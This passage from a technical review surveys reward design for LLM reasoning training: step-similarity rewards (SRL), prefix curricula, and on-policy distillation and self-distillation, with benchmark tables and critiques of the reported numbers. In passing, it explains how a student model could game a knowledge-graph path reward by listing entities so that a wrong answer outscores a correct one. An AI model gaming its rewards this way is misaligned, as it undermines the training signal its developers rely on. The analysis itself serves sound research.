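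Their paper also supports one way of making outcome marks denser. If a program can restart the model from the middle of a rollout, it can sample several endings and estimate the chance of success from that point. Jia and colleagues prove that the change in this chance caused by a step is a valid step reward, because maximising the total change leads to the same best policy as maximising the original reward. Using the chance itself as the reward can lead to a worse policy. Estimating the chance takes many extra rollouts, and nearly all the estimates will be zero where the student almost never succeeds.

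## Rewarding each step for matching an expert's step

Another way to judge unfinished work is to compare the student's next step with the one in an expert solution. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) built a reward from this comparison in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. They designed the method, SRL, for small models and for problems so hard that outcome-reward RL rarely finds a correct rollout.

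### Turning one solution into many exercises

Each problem in their dataset, s1K-1.1, comes with a long trace and a shorter final solution, both from DeepSeek-R1. SRL takes its expert steps from the solution and doesn't use the trace. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each solution as a numbered list of titled steps, and the team discarded any that did not fit the format.

A solution with $N$ steps becomes $N-1$ partial problems. In partial problem $k$, the student sees the original problem and the expert's first $k-1$ steps, and has to write step $k$. A six-step solution makes five partial problems, with zero to four of the expert's steps filled in. The student never has to write the sixth step, where the answer usually appears, so the reward doesn't depend on reaching the right answer.

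The student thinks first, for as long as it likes, and then writes one step. A program ignores the thinking and scores the step by its overlap with the expert's:

$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

$T$ is the combined length of the two steps, and $M$ is the number of matching elements, such as words or characters. To find $M$, the program takes the longest run of elements that occurs in both steps, then repeats the search on either side of that run. If the expert wrote "subtract 2x from both sides" and the student writes "add 2x to both sides", each step has five words, and the steps share "2x", "both" and "sides" in the same order, so the score is $2 \times 3 / 10 = 0.6$. Identical steps score 1, and a response in the wrong format gets −1.

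The student attempts each partial problem eight times, and GRPO compares the scores. The scores usually differ even if every attempt is wrong, so a hard problem can still contribute to training. With only four attempts, for example, scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.12, which gives advantages of −1.63, 0, +0.82 and +0.82. GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so thinking that leads to a close match also becomes more likely, although the program never scores the thinking directly.

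GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which magnifies small differences when the scores are nearly equal. Four attempts scoring 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51 would get advantages of −1 and +1, as large as those for two wrong answers and two right ones, even though a difference of 0.01 probably means nothing. SRL drops any group whose standard deviation is below a threshold and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

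The method still has the exposure bias of SFT, because during training the student always continues from the expert's steps rather than its own.

### What the student gained

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1K-1.1, a set of roughly 1,000 problems, and held out 60 of them to choose each run's best checkpoint. They tested it on AMC 2023, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems.

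| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on R1's full traces | 16.6 |
| SFT on R1's final solutions | 16.3 |
| Outcome-reward RL | 24.5 |
| SFT on final solutions, then outcome-reward RL | 17.4 |
| SRL | 27.6 (26.9 when recalculated) |
| SRL, then outcome-reward RL | 28.3 |

The February 2026 version of the paper still lists an average of 27.6 for SRL alone, but the seven scores in that row average 26.9. The listed average would be right if one of the AMC scores were 55.0 instead of 50.0, so the misprint could be in either the average or that AMC score.

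The gains are also less certain than they look from the averages. Six of the seven numbers in each average come from 100 competition problems, because each of the three competitions counts twice, once as an average over 32 attempts and once as a single run in which the model always picks its most likely token. In the single runs on AIME 2024, SRL scored 16.7% and the untrained model 13.3%, a difference of one problem. Without the single runs, the average rises by about 2 points, from 25.6 before training to 27.6 after SRL and outcome-reward RL, compared with 3.7 points when they are included.

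The damage from SFT is much larger and fits what Luo and colleagues found when they trained small models on too few long traces. SFT can still work well when data are plentiful. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 1.2 million traces and reached 69% on AIME 2024, while the best SRL student averaged 13.3% over 32 attempts. SRL is therefore mainly of interest where expert solutions are scarce.

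SRL also seems to teach something different from SFT on long traces. The student's responses stayed about as long as before, so the gain didn't come from writing more, but some began to alternate between thinking and writing out steps, with a plan at the start or a check near the end. SRL followed by outcome-reward RL raised the score of a smaller student, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, from 16.4 to 19.5, while outcome-reward RL alone raised it to 17.7.

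Deng and colleagues tested whether denser rewards help by comparing three rewards on the 7-billion-parameter student. Rewarding only the final answer gave an average of 24.5, rewarding the whole solution's similarity to the expert's gave 25.9, and rewarding each step gave 27.6 as printed, or 26.9 as recalculated. Using the recalculated figure, step rewards beat whole-solution rewards by 1.0 point, a small difference on so few problems. The step version also starts the student partway through the expert's solution, which could help by itself. Its result depends heavily on the filter that removes groups with similar scores. Without the filter, the SRL student averaged 24.7, almost exactly its starting average.

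The method did better in software engineering, where a step is a command that the model sends to a computer. Deng and colleagues took 5,000 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing programming problems, all with correct final code, and cut them into 134,000 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on these steps and tested it on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public projects. When the trained model had to find the relevant files and then fix the bug, it solved 8.6%, compared with 3.2% before training and 4.2% for SWE-Gym-7B, an SFT model trained from the same base model. When it was given the right files, it solved 14.8%, compared with 8.4% for SWE-Gym-7B. But SWE-Gym-7B had learned from different, older data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

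### Starting closer to the answer

Expert text can make a problem easier even when the student isn't rewarded for matching it. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the student most of a correct solution and let it finish, then moved the starting point back towards the beginning. Their method, R3, rewards only the final answer, apart from a small partial reward for wrong numerical answers in mathematics.

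Suppose a solution has ten steps and the student gets each one right a third of the time. It succeeds about once in 59,000 attempts when it starts from the beginning, but once in three when it starts just before the last step. After it has learned the last step, it can start one step earlier and again has only one new step to learn. The amount of exploration needed then grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially.

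When the starting point moved in stages, accuracy dropped sharply at each change, and the final result was only slightly better than ordinary RL. R3 therefore mixes starting points from five or six places in the solution throughout training. With Llama2-7B, it beat ordinary RL by an average of 4.1 points and SFT by 5.4 across eight tasks, including grade-school mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. These tasks need much shorter reasoning than competition mathematics.

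R3 still gives the student one score per rollout, so its reward is not dense. The expert text changes how often that score is positive. It also narrows down the source of an error, since a rollout that starts near the end of the expert's solution can fail only because of the few steps the student wrote. A student that reaches the right answer through different steps from the expert's gets full credit.

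Deng and colleagues ran R3 on their own data as a baseline, and it averaged 26.6. They conclude that SRL gives a more robust signal on hard problems, citing AIME 2024, where SRL averaged 13.2% over 32 attempts and R3 averaged 10.0%. But R3 was slightly ahead on AIME 2025, and SRL's recalculated overall average is only 0.3 points higher than R3's. Both methods start the student from the expert's partial solutions, which may explain much of SRL's gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because rewarding whole-solution similarity scored above outcome-reward RL without giving the student partial solutions.

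Newer methods apply the same idea to long traces. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in a popular RL dataset when given 32 attempts at each. They improved training by adding the opening of a human-written solution to some copies of each hard problem and telling the student to build on it. The best results on recent competitions were 58% for a single attempt and 83% for 16 attempts, up from 48% and 77%. Encouraging more random exploration did not help. Adding easier problems did not help either, because RL kept improving the student's accuracy on those while progress on the hard ones stalled. Chandra and colleagues and Ren and colleagues found that human solutions make poor targets for SFT, but the *POPE* results suggest that they can still be useful hints.

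In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained correct traces without a stronger expert. They chose 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts, then kept sampling from that model until it produced one correct trace for each. They cut each trace at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and ran RL on the resulting prefixed problems together with the originals. The student trained only on its own continuations, not on the prefixes. Its accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025, a university-run competition. The method reached a given accuracy with about half the computation of SFT on the same traces followed by RL, even counting the computation used to find the traces.

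Training on prefixed problems alone also improved the student's accuracy on the same problems without a prefix. The student did more than learn to reproduce the prefix. On one problem, most prefixes referred to the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and about 90% of the student's responses initially used it. During training, that share fell steadily, while an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, initially in under 2% of responses, became more common. The change carried over to the problem without a prefix. A reward for similarity to the original trace would have hindered this improvement.

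#### Adjusting the head start

Even a well-chosen prefix becomes too helpful as the student improves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) therefore adjusts the prefix's length during training to keep the success rate near 50%, where right-or-wrong marks carry the most information. A group of eight rollouts has 16 right-wrong pairs when four are right, compared with seven when only one is right.

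The method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, measures the success rate over every ten updates and lengthens or shortens all prefixes accordingly. Harder problems get somewhat longer prefixes. In the last fifth of training, a falling limit shortens every prefix to zero, so the student finishes training without them. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B after training on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. All the trained students used the same amount of computation and were tested without a prefix.

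| Training | 1,000 held-out hard problems | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 6.5% |
| GRPO | 30.1% | 10.1% |
| SFT on the solutions, then GRPO | 33.1% | 11.0% |
| GRPO with fixed prefixes | 36.2% | 13.7% |
| GRPO with adjusted prefixes | 48.2% | 17.2% |

The difference on the held-out problems is far larger than the margin of error of about 3 points, while the margins of error on AIME are up to 8.5 points. Aiming for any success rate between 37.5% and 62.5% worked about equally well, but aiming for 12.5% lowered the held-out score to 41.9%. The gain over plain GRPO was 22 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter student and 9 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller student may have gained more because small students face more problems they never solve.

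Shorter rollouts let the adjusted method go through the data about twice, while plain GRPO went through it once. Plain GRPO still performed worse when given the same number of updates, which took more computation. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to calibrate the prefixes, which happens once per model. One researcher did the work and has not released the training code.

### When a good step uses different words

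A similarity reward can score a wrong step above a right one, because it measures only how close the text is to the expert's. The step "add 2x to both sides" scored 0.6, though it is the opposite of what the expert did. A student who writes "take 2x from each side" is correct but scores 0.4, because only "2x" and "from" match. Comparing characters instead of words, as Python's standard comparison tool does for plain text, still puts the wrong step ahead, by 0.72 to 0.69. If both steps were in the same group, GRPO would make the wrong one more likely relative to the right one.

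A valid alternative step can score even lower than a paraphrase of the expert's step. If the expert factors a quadratic equation and the student uses the quadratic formula, the two steps may share almost no text. SRL limits the harm by not scoring the student's thinking and by starting each exercise from the point the expert had reached, where fewer next steps make sense. Outcome-reward RL afterwards can also restore approaches that SRL discouraged, provided the student still tries them sometimes. Deng and colleagues leave the effect of different similarity measures to future work.

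The problem grows when the comparison covers a whole trace. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaPO*, add a similarity score called ROUGE-L to the usual rewards for correctness and format. It relies on the longest shared sequence (LCS), the measure that Guha and colleagues used to catch copied test questions, but counts tokens instead of characters:

$$R_{\text{sem}} = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}(o, y^*)}{|o| + |y^*|}$$

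Here $o$ is the student's trace and $y^*$ is the reference solution. The reward is the same fraction as in SRL, but with a looser way of counting matches. It heavily penalises long traces. If the reference has 500 tokens and the trace contains all of them in order, a 1,000-token trace scores 0.67 and a 5,000-token trace scores 0.18. Checks and abandoned approaches lower the score even when they help the student find the answer.

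LambdaPO's results are weak evidence on whether the overlap reward helps, because the method also changes how GRPO computes advantages, comparing rollouts in pairs. With both changes, the average over four benchmarks was 76.5 for Qwen3-4B and 56.4 for Phi-4-mini, each about one point above GRPO. Yuan and colleagues report that the overlap reward contributed a gain on AIME, but give no numbers for it in the text.

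Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, compared trace overlap with a reward that looks only for essential facts. They used a medical knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form of triples such as a drug, the relation "may treat" and a disease. Each multiple-choice question comes from a path of linked triples, so the facts needed to answer it are known. The path reward is based on coverage:

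$$\text{coverage}(r, P) = \frac{|T(r) \cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|}$$

where $T(r)$ is the set of words in the student's trace and $T(P)$ is the set of words naming the entities on the path. For trace overlap they used Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that the trace and a reference trace share, divided by the number that occur in either. Jaccard similarity ignores order, so "A causes B" and "B causes A" match perfectly. It also falls whenever the student uses a word that the reference lacks, while path coverage doesn't.

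Kansal and Jha conclude that trace overlap encourages imitation of style and that the path reward works better, but their results are more mixed than that. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B after RL without any SFT, and every run included a reward for correct answers. The untrained model scored 65.0%.

| Training examples | Correct answers only | With trace overlap | With path reward |
|---|---|---|---|
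| 5,000 | 69.4% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| 10,000 | 67.6% | 65.7% | 64.2% |
| 24,660 | 70.2% | 65.8% | 68.4% |

Trace overlap scored slightly higher than the path reward in the two smaller runs and lower only in the largest. Adding either one gave a lower score than rewarding correct answers alone. The evidence for the path reward comes from RL after SFT, where adding it to a reward that strongly penalizes wrong answers raised the score from 79.5% to 82.2%. Kansal and Jha did not test trace overlap by itself at that stage, so it's unclear which of the two is better after SFT.

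A student can also exploit the path reward by mentioning the right entities without connecting them correctly. In the final version, a correct answer scores 0.1 and a wrong one scores −1, while covering the whole path adds as much as 1.5. A wrong answer that names every entity can therefore total 0.5, more than a correct answer that names none. Kansal and Jha add a penalty for repetition to make the reward harder to exploit, but a wrong answer can still outscore a correct one in this way.

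Comparing meaning instead of words would fix the problem with paraphrases but create others. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) presents a method for models that carry out long tasks. It uses a separate model to score how similar each step of a failed attempt is to each step of a successful one. According to the paper, long tasks produce many similar-looking steps, such as retries and repeated navigation, that make no progress. A step therefore earns credit only if it matches a later point in the successful attempt than any already credited, so repeating a step earns nothing more.

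Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DRT*, go further in allowing for other routes. They train a model to reason about images, using a 235-billion-parameter language model to judge how many of the reference steps each rollout reproduces. Matching steps earn partial credit only when the final answer is wrong. A correct answer gets the full main reward whatever route the model took, and valid steps outside the reference can earn a bonus. The trained model used 5.5 times fewer tokens than Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and scored 1.3 points higher, but it had also gone through SFT on compact traces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Running such a large judge on every rollout also takes far more compute than comparing strings.

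## Letting a teacher model score every token

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token of the student's own rollout. This penalizes different wording less than a reward for text overlap does. A paraphrase usually lowers the student's score only a little, because the teacher assigns some probability to several ways of continuing.

### How the scoring works

In each update, the student samples rollouts, and the software records the probability the student gave to every token it wrote. The teacher then reads each rollout and computes the probability it would have given to those same tokens. Because the teacher writes nothing, a single pass through its network scores the whole rollout. The advantage of each token is

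$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is $\ln(0.05/0.5) \approx -2.30$, and the update makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is $\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx +0.59$, and the update makes it more likely. No program checks the final answer.

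Averaged over the student's choices, the advantage can't be positive. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The advantages are +0.59 and −1.61, so their average is −0.51. This average is the negative of the reverse KL divergence at this position, and it is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities. A single sampled token gives a noisy estimate of it. Scoring several likely tokens, or the whole vocabulary, reduces the noise but takes more computation and memory.

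Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the scores with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A small Qwen model treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, a much larger Qwen model, penalised the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that was entirely predictable from the text before it.

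The idea is older than reasoning models. Thinking Machines Lab credits DAgger, a 2010 method by Ross and colleagues in which an expert provides the right action for situations the learner has reached. In 2023, Gu and colleagues' MiniLLM and a paper by Agarwal and colleagues applied on-policy distillation to language models. The technique is simple to add to existing RL software. If the code already has a KL penalty towards a reference model, a developer can replace that model with the teacher.

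Scoring every token requires the teacher's probabilities for text it did not write, so access to its finished answers isn't enough. In the standard form, the two models must also divide text into the same tokens, so Sang and colleagues paired each student with a teacher from its own model family.

### What the traces contribute

On-policy distillation can train on problems without traces, but it works better after SFT on traces. The teacher can score only what the student generates, so a useful method that never appears in the student's samples gets no reward. SFT raises the probability of the teacher's tokens whether or not the student would have sampled them.

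The two methods also differ in how strongly they push the student to learn all of the teacher's approaches. SFT reduces the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher writes. The reverse KL divergence penalises the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't, so the student can keep the penalty low by learning only one of the teacher's several approaches.

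Sang and colleagues measured how much each stage contributed, using Qwen3-1.7B as the student and two larger RL-trained models as teachers. The warm-up trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities on text the teacher had written.

| Training of the student | MATH-500, 8B teacher | AIME 2024, 8B teacher | MATH-500, 14B teacher | AIME 2024, 14B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, then on-policy distillation | 79.3% | 25.2% | 78.6% | 24.6% |
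| On-policy distillation only | 77.6% | 23.0% | 77.1% | 22.8% |
| SFT on the teacher's text only | 76.0% | 22.4% | 76.5% | 21.5% |

Most of these gaps are only one to three points, with standard errors of about 1 point on MATH-500 and 1.5 on AIME. But the order is the same in all four columns, which makes it more believable than any single gap.

Other experiments suggest that on-policy distillation adds few abilities of its own. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. With one teacher, its accuracy on the 2024 to 2026 AIME exams rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. The trained student's advantage over the original shrank as both got more attempts, and disappeared at 256. Some problems at first seemed solvable only after training, but none of these exceptions remained after the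 team gave the original student 768 more attempts at each and checked solutions by hand.

Both teachers in that test were trained with RL from the same model as the student, so they may have had little new to teach. But *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same convergence at up to 1,024 attempts with larger teachers and an untuned Qwen3-1.7B student. If this holds more widely, a student has to learn unfamiliar methods from SFT or earlier training, and on-policy distillation then makes it use them more reliably.

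The source of the traces matters too. In *Lightning OPD*, Wu, Han and Cai (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on traces from one of two models, then scored its rollouts with either the same model or the other one. The table shows AIME 2024 accuracy.

| Source of the SFT traces | Qwen3-32B scores the rollouts | QwQ-32B scores the rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.5% | 64.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 65.0% | 66.5% |

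Using the same model for both stages gave the best result in each row and column. The pattern also held for a 4-billion-parameter student, though one gap was only 0.4 points. Wu and colleagues argue that changing teachers biases the updates, because the new scores pull the student away from the habits it has just learned. Many developers train on whichever traces are best and use a different model as the scorer. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, used traces from QwQ-32B and scores from a Qwen3 model.

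### What it costs

Alibaba's Qwen team published the comparison that drew much of the attention to on-policy distillation. The team took a student model already trained on a teacher's text and applied either RL or on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the figures.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
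| Then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher on both tests using a tenth of the GPU time. The 1,800 GPU hours it used don't include training the teacher, so a developer without a suitable teacher would need more.

Thinking Machines Lab obtained a similar gain with Qwen3-8B-Base. After SFT on 400,000 examples, the student scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation, using roughly 77,000 prompts, then raised its score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken 9 times as much compute if the extra traces already existed, or 30 times as much if they had to be generated.

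That comparison uses an extrapolated SFT score for 2 million examples, so the compute saving depends on the log-linear trend continuing. The company's estimate that RL would take about as much compute as the extra SFT is also indirect, since it relies on the Qwen team's GPU-hours and assumptions about the training software. Its estimate of the teacher's compute was conservative because it assumed a 32-billion-parameter teacher, while the one it used had 8 billion parameters and worked slightly better.

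The 9-to-30-fold saving in computation also applies only to the last 10 points, because both routes begin with training on the same 400,000 examples. If that stage is included on both sides, the company's own estimates of computation put the saving at about 3.4-fold when the traces already exist and 4.4-fold when the developer has to generate them. These figures are still large, and they are a better guide for someone starting from a base model.

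### Merging and restoring abilities

Developers of large models use the method to combine several specialists into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's flagship series, describes replacing a stage of RL on mixed tasks entirely with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or programming, with fine-tuning followed by GRPO. A single student then learned from more than ten of these specialists by minimising

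$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. RL still finds the solutions, and distillation moves them into one model.

DeepSeek compares the student's and teachers' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, because it found that scoring only the sampled token gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. Storing all those probabilities would be impractical with a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens and teachers that may have trillions of parameters, so the software saves the outputs of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the probabilities when needed.

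Other large developers have adopted versions of this method. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash also learned from several domain teachers, and its training can mix their token scores with outcome rewards. The survey describes similar designs in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 and in KAT-Coder-V2. Adoption shows that these teams found the method practical at scale, but not how much it contributed to the models' performance.

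When later training damages a model's abilities, an earlier version of the model can serve as the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, on prompts unrelated to the documents, brought instruction following back to 83%, while the document score rose to 41%.

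The teacher's scores can also change how long a student reasons. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles*, a post about open-source training software, engineers used RL to teach a copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to solve math problems in fewer tokens. They then distilled that copy back into the original model with the task reward set to zero. The student's score on held-out problems rose from 84.6% to 89.5%, while its typical response during training fell from about 18,600 tokens to about 6,000. The test used one model and one dataset.

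### Storing the teacher's scores

Standard on-policy distillation keeps the teacher running throughout training, because the student changes after every update and its new rollouts need new scores. For a large teacher, this takes several extra GPUs. Lightning OPD, a method from Wu and colleagues, avoids this. The fine-tuned student generates all its rollouts before distillation begins, the teacher scores them once, and training reuses the stored scores. Only the student's probabilities change between updates.

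The rollouts are strictly on-policy only for the first update. After that, the student trains on text from an earlier version of itself. Treating this text as on-policy works if the student stays close to its starting point, and Wu and colleagues found that it moved only modestly.

| Student | Method | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | SFT only | 56.7% | Not included |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Standard | 65.4% | 72 |
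| Qwen3-4B-Base | Stored scores | 68.1% | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT only | 63.7% | Not included |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Standard | 68.5% | 120 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Stored scores | 69.9% | 30 |

The small leads over the standard method on a 30-problem exam aren't enough to show that stored scores are better, but there is no sign of a loss. The GPU hours cover generating the rollouts, scoring them and training on them. They exclude the earlier SFT stage and the compute used to generate its traces, so turning a base model into a reasoning model takes more than 30 GPU hours.

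A mismatch between teachers does more harm when the scores are stored. With traces from Qwen3-32B and stored scores from QwQ-32B, the 8-billion-parameter student did 6.8 points worse than when Qwen3-32B supplied both. With the standard method, the drop was 3.7 points, probably because its fresh rollouts let the student partly recover.

### Learning from a weaker model

Ordinary distillation is of little use to a student that is already better than any available teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) paired a 7-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher trained with RL. On AIME 2024, the student started at 56.7% and the teacher scored 51.3%. Standard on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%.

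Their alternative, Direct-OPD, transfers only what RL changed in the small model. Each token's reward compares the small model after RL, $\pi_T$, with the same model before RL, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If RL raised the small model's probability for a token from 0.1 to 0.3, the reward is $\ln 3 \approx +1.10$, even if the larger student already gives that token a probability of 0.6. A separate penalty keeps the student close to its own starting point.

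The formula comes from a known result about RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The best possible policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a problem. The change in the model's probabilities therefore recovers the reward that produced it, apart from scale and a constant. This is exact only if RL reached its optimum. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), a follow-up, treats the result as motivation and doesn't assume that a real training run gets that far.

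With this reward, the same student rose from 56.7% to 63.1%. Qwen3-4B, which was also ahead of the teacher, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, and the weaker Qwen3-1.7B rose from 48.3% to 58.3%. The Qwen3-1.7B run took about 32 GPU-hours on eight GPUs, but the method requires running RL on a small model first. In the team's compute comparison, 1,500 steps of RL took 160 hours on 32 GPUs for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one. A developer who has to run the small model's RL therefore saves about half the compute of running RL on the larger model, while one who can download a small model's versions from before and after RL saves nearly all of it.

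A higher reward did not reliably mean a better student. Feng and colleagues found that the student could start generating text to which both versions of the small model assigned low probability, where the ratio between their probabilities was large but meaningless. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each rollout gave an average AIME score of 48.8%, compared with 45.6% for 6,000 tokens, possibly because the small models' scores were less reliable later in the text.

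### Teachers that are plausibly wrong

The standard score doesn't depend on whether the rollout is correct. A teacher may give high probability to a convincing mistake, or low probability to a correct solution that uses an approach it seldom takes. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic check of the answer to decide when to apply the teacher's scores.

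For each rollout, the method sums the teacher's log-probabilities to get $L_T$ and the student's to get $L_S$. If the rollout did better than its group's average, training uses the teacher's scores only when $L_T > L_S$. Otherwise, it uses them only when $L_T < L_S$. The method drops the remaining rollouts because the teacher's scores conflict with the result of the check. When the teacher gives a correct solution a lower probability than the student does, training therefore neither discourages nor reinforces that solution.

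With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student and a 14-billion-parameter teacher, the gated method averaged 46.9 on six benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for ordinary reverse-KL distillation. When the models could write about 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the gated method averaged 53.7, ordinary distillation 50.9, and the untrained student 45.6. Both forms of distillation made the student worse at following instructions, by about 3.5 points with the gate and about 6 without it.

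Two later methods use the same information differently. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) has the teacher attempt each problem and checks its answers to decide whether to use its scores for that problem. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) computes the correlation between the teacher's total score and the checked result across several rollouts, then multiplies the token scores by it. A negative correlation flips the sign of the token scores, so the student moves away from tokens the teacher scores highly. Unlike ordinary on-policy distillation, all three methods need answers that a program can check.

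### Where to spend the RL

Sang and colleagues' finding that scarce problems are best used for RL on the teacher also held for code generation. On two programming benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student that learned from such a teacher scored 3.3 and 3.8 points higher than one trained directly with RL.

RL on the student becomes worthwhile again after distillation. A student distilled on half the problems scored 75.4% on MATH-500. GRPO on the unused half raised this to 78.5%, while the same number of updates on problems it had already seen gave only 75.7%, so the gain came from the new problems. Using the second half for distillation instead scored 0.8 points higher than GRPO, but that difference is too small to show which is better.

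*RL Starts before RL* (2026) also finds that on-policy distillation is good preparation for RL. It led to better final results than RL alone or SFT followed by RL, even when distillation had barely improved accuracy. For this purpose, forward KL worked better than reverse KL, and the paper suggests that keeping some uncertainty in the student's choices may help it explore during RL.

### A model that scores itself with the solution in hand

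A trace dataset can also replace the stronger teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that has the reference solution $s$ in its prompt. In log-probability form, the score of each token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{copy}}(y_t \mid x, s, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Tokens that become more likely once the solution is known get a positive score. The method needs no larger model. Earlier studies reported gains, mostly with models that don't write long traces.

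In tests by Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), reported in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, on-policy self-distillation made long-reasoning models worse. They trained five such models on 15,000 OpenThoughts problems with the full reference solutions. They averaged the scores over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, allowing up to 38,912 tokens per response.

| Model | Before | After self-distillation |
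|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

The OLMo difference is small, but the direction is the same for all five models, and three repeat runs gave the same pattern. One obvious possible cause is the training limit of 4,096 tokens per rollout, which is far shorter than these models' usual traces. Kaur and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B under the same limit with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The student's average rose to 39.2% when the teacher's prompt left out the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the prompt included it. Including the solution therefore did harm, and the short limit can't be the whole explanation.

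The token scores suggest why. A teacher that already has the solution has little need to reconsider, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". In one rollout that reached the right answer, the teacher with the solution gave the word "but" an advantage of −12.70. The student then learns to check its work less, although it won't have the solutions to new problems. After training with the informed 8-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen3-1.7B used "wait" 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.85. Training with the uninformed teacher left the rate almost unchanged, at 3.79.

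The damage appeared mainly in long responses. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled models did about as well as before or better, because they had learned to write shorter responses. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they gained less from the extra tokens than they had before. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution, and training Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off left its score almost unchanged, at 59.0%.

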